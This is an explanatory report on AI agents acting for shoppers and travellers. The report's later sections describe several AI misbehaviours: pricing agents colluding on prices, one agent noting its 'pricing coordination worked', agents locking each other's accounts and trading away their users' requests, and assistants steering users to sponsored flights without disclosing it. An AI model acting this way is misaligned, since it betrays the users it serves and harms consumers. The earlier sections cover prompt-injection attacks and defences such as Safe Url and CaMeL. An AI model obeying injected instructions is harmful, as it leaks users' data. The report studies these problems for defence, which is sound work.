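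OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The worker should help people whose parcels arrived late or broken, but some callers will lie about a missing refund or make threats. The employer expects staff to be misled sometimes, so it also uses software to cap refunds and flag likely phishing emails. A caller who persuades the worker to give a refund still can't get the cap raised. OpenAI wants to protect agents in the same way, by limiting the harm a successful manipulation can do instead of trying to recognise every attempt.

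OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from software security, to decide where the limits should go. A source is anything that lets an attacker influence the system, such as a web page the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending a message. An attack needs both, so a developer who can't make every web page safe can still control what the agent does after reading one.

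Most of the attacks OpenAI sees are meant to make ChatGPT send secrets from a conversation to a third party. In most known cases, the model refuses because of its safety training. For the remaining cases, OpenAI built Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send out something it learned in the conversation. Opening a link can leak a secret, because the web address itself can contain it. When Safe Url detects a possible leak, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task.

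The same check applies when the agent opens pages in OpenAI's Atlas browser or runs searches in Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long investigations. Apps that ChatGPT creates or uses run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can detect unexpected communications and prompt the user for consent.

Users can respond to a Safe Url warning fairly easily because they don't need to know whether anyone manipulated the agent. A traveller, for example, can refuse on seeing that the agent is about to send a passport number to an unfamiliar address. But OpenAI's account doesn't include figures for how many leaks Safe Url catches or how often it interrupts a harmless request.

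### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

Safe Url checks what an agent is about to send. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, also tries to stop untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest hotel near the station that includes breakfast, and wants the agent to book it. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

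1. One AI model reads the traveller's request, but not the hotels' websites, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program searches for hotels, compares their prices, locations and breakfasts, and books the cheapest suitable one.
2. A second model reads the websites and supplies the facts that the program asks for, such as each hotel's price. It has no tools, so it can't send messages or make payments.
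3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the data and its origin against a set of security rules. One rule might allow the traveller's passport number to go only to the hotel that the program selected.

If a hotel's website contains an instruction to send the passport number somewhere else, the second model may be fooled, but it can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the website. The Frontier Model Forum describes the guarantee as deterministic, meaning it comes from fixed rules in code and doesn't depend on an AI recognising the attack.

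Flaws in the rules or the interpreter weaken the guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for adapting the design to businesses, points out that even a restricted form of Python has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow. It recommends using a simpler language designed for security.

CaMeL also makes agents somewhat less useful. It works badly when the agent can't know what to do until it has read something, as when a traveller asks the agent to follow the directions in a friend's email. James Peters-Gill and colleagues, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), call the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and attacks. On the same test, CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences, such as restricting which tools the agent can use or marking untrusted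 text so that the model can recognise it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the design to groups of agents, since an injection that one agent reads can spread to another when the first passes on its work. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against the extended version on one benchmark. On another, the extended version completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than agents that each had their own safeguards. That is a small loss if an attack could empty a bank account, but since those agents already had protection, the comparison doesn't show how much performance an unprotected agent would lose by adding CaMeL.

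Like the message firewall, CaMeL blocks instructions but not false claims. If a hotel falsely states on its website that breakfast is included, the second model will report the claim correctly, the interpreter will record that it came from the hotel, and the program may book the room, with every step following the traveller's plan.

Knowing where a fact came from could still help. The traveller could add a rule that star ratings must come from an independent booking site, and the interpreter could enforce it. This would be an improvement only if the site is more reliable than the hotel.

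### How often attacks still succeed

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, includes results from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses software tools or operates a computer through its screen. Gray Swan took the 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that had worked against several models. The attacks are meant to cause serious and irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

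An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. For Claude Opus 5, a slightly older model, the chances were 0.4% and 4.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another company, with attackers succeeding 9.2% of the time given 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison may not be quite fair, because the Claude models had Anthropic's general-purpose blocking classifiers switched on, while the other companies' public models may or may not have had extra safeguards.

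The rates also depend on how good the attacks are. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a 2.0% rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts in an earlier Gray Swan test. The September figure for the same model is more than twice as high. The 670 new attacks in the later results probably explain much of the increase, though those results also added nine new scenarios.

Anthropic also reports tests with and without safeguards built specifically to stop injection. The main safeguard is a set of "probes" that inspect what the agent has read before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic used a stronger setting called auto mode, which also blocks potentially dangerous actions. The table shows the share of injection attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1.

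| Test | Source of the attacks | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Public competitions | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Browser | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Operating a computer | Automated attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding | Automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding | Stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

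The probes stopped more than three quarters of the coding attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. So filters that inspect incoming text can be worth having, even if OpenAI is right that they miss many of the best attacks. But the stronger attacker had 200 attempts at each of the 40 coding scenarios, and even with probes it succeeded at least once in 36 of them.

Anthropic considers the coding tests harsher than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it used for testing. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. These obstacles matter less for a popular shopping agent, because a dishonest seller could subscribe to it and practise attacks in private.

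The zero in the browser test should also be read with care. Anthropic ran 1,100 attempts across 110 scenarios, using attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, not Fable 5.1 in auto mode. The result shows that the safeguards stop attacks like these, but not how well they would stop an attacker who had studied them. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

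One of Anthropic's other safety measures made the coding results worse. When a classifier flags a request that could help with hacking, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger coding attacker occurred on a request that Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. A user who books hotels should trigger this classifier less often than a programmer. Still, requests passed to older models accounted for 21 of the 29 browser attacks that succeeded without safeguards.

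Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* summarises OpenAI's October results for resisting indirect injection, in which GPT-6 Sol, for paying users, scored 97.13% and GPT-6 Luna, for free users, scored 95.80%. If these scores are the share of attacks that failed, about 3 in 100 attacks succeeded against Sol and 4 in 100 against Luna. OpenAI used its own automated attack method, so the scores don't show whether its models are safer than Anthropic's.

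Outside testers also continue to find weaknesses. The security company PromptArmor built *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and says no other known benchmark has managed this. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but a single working attack shows that a model isn't immune. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

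### Limits, confirmations and their cost to users

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers not rely on detection alone, but also set some limits outside the model, where no text the agent reads can change them. A developer can give an agent access to a sensitive file for one task only, let it email only approved recipients, or have it browse without being logged in to the user's accounts. These limits leave the agent with less to leak and fewer ways to do damage if an attack succeeds.

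One way to decide which limits an agent needs is to check whether it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". It is especially dangerous because an attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. Meta has proposed that agents should not have all three at once, and the Forum suggests this rule may suit higher-risk uses.

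A travel agent has trouble following that rule. It has the traveller's passport number, reads what hotels write and sends them bookings. A developer could split the job between two agents, so that one compares hotels without access to any private data and the other makes the booking without reading the hotels' sales talk. But the first agent might pick an unsuitable hotel, because it wouldn't have been told that the traveller uses a wheelchair or has to leave by six in the morning.

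The Forum acknowledges that tighter limits make agents less useful. It gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. If the agent lost its access after each update, the user would have to grant it again the next day, which would remove much of the benefit of using the agent.

Another common protection is for the agent to ask the user for approval before any high-stakes or irreversible action. This gives the user a chance to stop mistakes as well as attacks.

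Frequent approval requests wear people out, though. Suppose an agent asks for approval ten times a day and one request in a thousand results from an attack. The user would approve harmless requests for an average of about 100 days before a harmful one appeared, and by then might be clicking "yes" without reading. The Frontier Model Forum warns that confirmations people click through can create an illusion of oversight. It suggests that people might step in only for consequential, sensitive or uncertain actions, while routine steps run without approval. Checking every output would also be impractical with several agents working in parallel.

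Confirmations also come too late for some attacks. Many agents keep a memory of earlier tasks, and an attacker can plant something there that affects later ones. The Forum notes that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after its source is gone. For example, an agent might read a hotel's website and wrongly record that its user prefers river views. Months later, it could ask the user to approve a more expensive room in another city, and neither of them would connect the request with the first hotel. Letting users read and correct their agent's memory would help if they took the time to do it.

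### What carries over to ordinary persuasion

Limits on actions are the easiest of these protections to reuse, because a spending cap works the same way whether a hotel injects an instruction, lies or makes a good argument.

But limits on what an agent can do protect less against persuasion than against injection. Injected instructions usually call for something the task doesn't require, such as sending private emails to a stranger, and a developer can block that without making the agent much less useful. A hotel that persuades the agent wants it to book a room, and so does the traveller. A rule against booking rooms would stop the agent from doing its job, and a spending cap would still let it book a bad one.

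Separating instructions from data helps even less against persuasion. A hotel has no right to give orders to a traveller's agent, so the agent can reject an injected order without checking whether anything in it is true. But the agent should consider the hotel's reasons for booking, because some may be true and relevant, such as breakfast being included. An agent that ignored everything sellers wrote would be very hard to persuade, but it would shop badly because it would miss facts like these.

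A low attack success rate isn't good evidence that an agent resists persuasion. Gray Swan's benchmark tests for harms such as leaked or deleted data, so an agent could be talked into paying for a river view its user didn't want and still get a perfect score. Sonnet 4.5, for instance, resisted the prompt injections in Microsoft's simulated market but usually took the first offer it received.

The two problems are becoming more alike in one respect. The email about the restructuring relied on a false claim of authority, so an agent could have resisted it by checking that claim with the user's employer. An agent that routinely checks such claims should also be harder for a dishonest seller to fool. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though it might not always be practical or cheap enough to use.

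## Collusion and divided loyalty among intermediaries

An agent that no seller could fool might still fail its user, because the problem can lie with the intermediaries themselves. The traveller in the hotel example could lose out in four ways without receiving a single manipulative message:

- Several hotels' agents keep their prices high together.
- The traveller's agent and the hotel's agent agree on terms that neither the traveller nor the hotel wanted.
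- Hotels pay the company that provides the traveller's agent.
- Both agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

### Sellers' agents that keep prices high

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents couldn't exchange messages. Their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention cooperation or that the competitor was also an AI.

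Each unit cost $1 to make. If each seller had chosen its best price given the other's, both would have charged about $1.47. A monopolist selling both products would have charged about $1.92. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above $1.47. Agents reminded not to "take actions which undermine profitability" earned close to what a monopolist would. Agents reminded that lower prices usually sell more charged about $1.69 on average.

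The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Their notes mentioned price wars in 239 sentences, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether the notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. When the agent chose again, it set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, so an agent that cut its price could expect the other to do the same.

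Newer models still set prices above the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices, the average was $1.79, 22% above the competitive price. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with those instructions and 29% with the other set.

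Real sellers differ from one another more than these pairs of agents did. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which differences matter for collusion, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both planning for the long run | 22% |
| One planning for the long run, one for the short run | 10% |
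| Two with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| A larger model and a smaller one | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

The result for unequal data supports the reasoning behind a US Justice Department case against RealPage, whose software helped landlords set rents. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) reports that a settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar the company from feeding competitors' current private data into its models.

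How a firm sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that two agents could keep prices high if they chose a new price every round using the full history of both sellers' prices. When both agents worked from summaries and revised their pricing every 25 rounds, they moved towards the competitive price.

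Agents that can talk to each other may coordinate more openly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost competed on price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one warned in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

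When the agents had no direct way to communicate, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices alone are weak evidence of it, because sellers with identical costs would also reach the same price if they competed hard. Anthropic doesn't report how far prices rose above cost in either case.

Other simulations have produced similar agreements. A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes a market with three buyers and three sellers in which every model tested used the message channel to set price floors. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) relays a report from Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Agents might also coordinate through signals that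 people reading their messages wouldn't notice.

A screening agent would struggle to protect the traveller from this. Each hotel could describe its room accurately and quote a price it intends to charge. Comparing prices, which exposed several bad deals in earlier cases, doesn't help if every hotel in the comparison has raised its price.

Garra tested three remedies on the agents with the higher-price instructions, running each seven times. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the agents' prices scored 0.57 with no remedy. Warning the agents that someone was monitoring the market lowered the score to 0.24, and deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits lowered it to 0.08. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level lowered it to −0.37, which is below the competitive price for the three-seller market.

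The traveller can't fine anyone, but their agent can look for a hotel outside the group, ideally one that uses a different method to set its prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a simpler learning algorithm, prices stayed within 2% to 8% of the competitive level.

### Agreements that neither owner wanted

Suppose the traveller most wants a room they can cancel, and the hotel most wants payment in advance. Two agents in a hurry to finish could settle on a room that the traveller can't cancel but pays for on arrival. Each agent would have won a concession, but neither the traveller nor the hotel would get what they most wanted.

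The closest experiment in Anthropic's report involves programming rather than buying and selling. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were deliberately getting in their way, and began to lock each other's accounts and shut down each other's work.

Anthropic ran 120 of these conflicts for each model, and 98% of those between copies of Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers then gave up what their users had asked for. One agent had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. A contest is better than sabotage, but a user who asked for one language and got another might reasonably question whether the agent had the authority to agree to that.

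That outcome still suited the winner's user. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed at the same time, which lowered their total reward.

Bad compromises should be easier to prevent than hidden commissions, because nobody gains from them. The traveller could forbid the agent to give up free cancellation without asking, and the hotel could do the same for advance payment. Either rule would have stopped the deal in the example.

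### Assistants that sellers pay

OpenAI has begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* reports that they appear in the free and $8-a-month plans. Advertising needn't affect an assistant's advice, but it gives the provider a reason to let advertisers influence that advice.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a company encourages them to favour its sponsors. In the test, 23 models acted as assistants for a booking company that earned commission from certain airlines. The models were asked to prioritise those airlines' flights but were free to recommend others. Each user asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

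Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended it to users who seemed well off 64% of the time and to users who seemed poor 49% of the time.

In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stopovers.

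These results show how models behave when a company asks them to favour sponsors. They aren't evidence that ChatGPT gives biased advice today, and newer models may behave differently.

The effect of a commission depends on how much weight the agent gives it. Suppose product A is worth $10 to the user, after subtracting its price, and pays the agent's provider nothing. Product B is worth $7 to the user and pays the provider $5. The agent scores each product like this:

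score = value to the user + *w* × commission

Here *w* is how much a dollar of commission counts compared with a dollar of value to the user. A always scores 10, and B scores 7 + 5*w*. The agent picks B when 7 + 5*w* > 10, that is, when *w* > 0.6.

| Weight on commission (*w*) | Score of A | Score of B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | A |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 | A |
| 0.6 | 10 | 10 | Either |
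| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | B |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | B |

The threshold is the user's loss divided by the commission, here 3/5. If B were worth $9.50 to the user, the agent would switch to B once *w* passed 0.1. So an agent that gives commission very little weight can still steer users to the slightly worse of two similar products, where they are least likely to notice.

A commission doesn't have to leave the user worse off. B creates $12 of total value and A creates $10. If the provider passed on $4 of its commission to the user, the user would get $11 from B and the provider would keep $1, so both would do better than with A.

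Wu and colleagues fitted a similar formula to their models' choices, with one weight for the user's gain and another for the company's. Changes in the commission rate had a less consistent effect than changes in the user's gain, but most models had a moderate to high baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. Asking a model to favour sponsors may therefore matter more than how much the sponsors pay.

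A provider can also influence the choice before the agent compares any products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, the other is better on a different feature, and their batteries are equally good. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mostly about the feature the question left out may truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant then recommends the sponsored pair.

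In 40 simulated cases, one-sided questions like this raised the share of sponsored picks from 40% to 70%, although the model making the recommendation wasn't told which product was sponsored. Li had told the model writing the questions to leave out the rival's advantage. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product but asked the model to remain helpful, changed no choices. The experiment shows that a provider could bias recommendations on purpose, but not that assistants do so without being told to.

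### One model on both sides

If the hotel's agent and the traveller's agent run on the same model, an argument that convinces one will probably convince the other. Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choices even when they have many options. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

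Shared habits can also turn one mistake into many. Human travel agents might each react differently to a doubtful claim, but if ten thousand travellers use the same model, a claim that fools one of their agents might fool nearly all of them. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they'll have different instructions and histories and won't all be Claude models.

Asking more copies of an agent for a second opinion may not help much. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates or investments. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. With most models, the groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts nearly always did. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Every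 group used a single model, so we can't tell whether mixed groups would do better.

A second copy of a model can still be useful if it has a different job. In the simulations with wardens, even a warden that ran on the same model as its target prevented much of the manipulation. It's unclear how much a shared model matters in bargaining. Every agent in Project Deal was a Claude model, so Anthropic couldn't compare the results with those from a market that included non-Claude agents.

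### Legal duties, disclosure and audits

A duty of loyalty is a legal obligation to put a client's interests ahead of one's own. Lawyers and trustees have this duty, and lawmakers could extend it to companies that provide AI agents. Under such a duty, the provider in the commission example would have to set *w* to zero, and the agent would pick A.

It would be harder to enforce with real products, because nobody knows that A is worth exactly $3 more to this user. A provider that recommended B could call it an honest mistake. Jenkins and colleagues also point out that the EU's AI Act assigns separate duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and that the logs needed to reconstruct a decision may belong to someone else.

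A provider couldn't satisfy the duty just by telling its model to be loyal, either. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A provider would have to test what its agent recommends, or stop asking it to favour sponsors.

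A duty of loyalty wouldn't stop hotels' agents from keeping prices high, because those agents are serving their owners. Preventing this is a matter for competition law. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Requiring providers to disclose payments would be less demanding. US regulators already treat a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on who paid. But in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, "Sponsored" labels and a warning didn't significantly change people's choices. People who saw the labels scored only 35% on average when asked which books the AI had promoted.

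Some paid influence contains no ad that could be labeled. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Qiu and Mei give the example of an assistant that advises someone to buy a good treadmill, without naming a brand, because a dominant maker has paid for that advice.

Users may be able to counter sponsored recommendations with a simple request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short prompt asking for a comparison table defeated these recommendations in twelve models. The method failed when the sponsored products were harmful, which is when users have the most to lose.

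Independent auditors could test whether payment influences an assistant's recommendations by changing only which product is sponsored. If the recommendation changes, and the auditor has repeated the test often enough to rule out chance, the payment must have influenced it. The auditor doesn't need to know which product is better for the user, but does need the provider's help to change the sponsor.

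Auditors also have to look at more than the final answer. Li had an AI judge review 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions. The judge rated every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although five had left the simulated shopper clearly worse off. When it assessed the questions instead, it flagged all 20 conversations. Bichler and colleagues similarly warn that the prompt and model alone aren't enough to predict whether a pricing agent will keep prices high.

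Outsiders can sometimes run an audit without the company's help. Candelon and colleagues describe how Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers shop for the same groceries through Instacart in December 2025. At one Safeway in Washington, the same dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. An agent could not have discovered these differences from its own shopper's price alone. Instacart said the price tests were random and used no personal data, and it ended them within two weeks of the report.

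### Separate screening agents and stores that block them

A traveller could also use a screening agent from a company that takes no money from sellers. In the commission example, that agent would value A at $10 and B at $7, and object to B. This wouldn't help with coordinated prices, and the traveller would have to pay for the service and trust another company with their data. Using a different company's model might reduce shared mistakes, but none of the experiments above tests that directly.

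The screening agent can object to B only if it knows that A exists. As Candelon and colleagues note, someone who sends an agent to shop doesn't see the products the agent left out. An independent screening agent would therefore have to do its own search, which some stores don't allow. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents while building its own. QVC lets agents complete purchases, and the fashion company Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout.

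Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user, and a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop this. An appeals court overturned the order in August 2026, reasoning that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers" when the agent acts on the user's instructions. In September the court declined to rehear the appeal, but the lawsuit continues.

Stores have good reasons to control access. Amazon says Comet entered its store without permission and disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. A store that can't tell agents from people will find it harder to investigate fraud or work out who is responsible for a mistaken order. It may also have to handle the return when an outside agent buys the wrong television.

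Agents can also overload a system that many people share. Anthropic had a group of agents compete for time on a computer system with limited capacity, and some checked for openings 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. Agents trying to buy concert tickets could overload a store's system in a similar way.

These reasons justify rules for agents better than they justify a ban on all agents except the store's own. A store could require agents to identify themselves, limit how often they send requests, and hold its own assistant to the same standards. As Perplexity argues, Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep rivals out, because it earns money when shoppers see sponsored listings. Perplexity would also profit from controlling what shoppers see.

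Walmart has chosen a middle course. Shoppers can find its products in Google's Gemini, but once they pick one, Walmart's assistant Sparky takes over the basket. An outside agent can compare Walmart with other stores up to that point, but Sparky controls any suggestions for extras.
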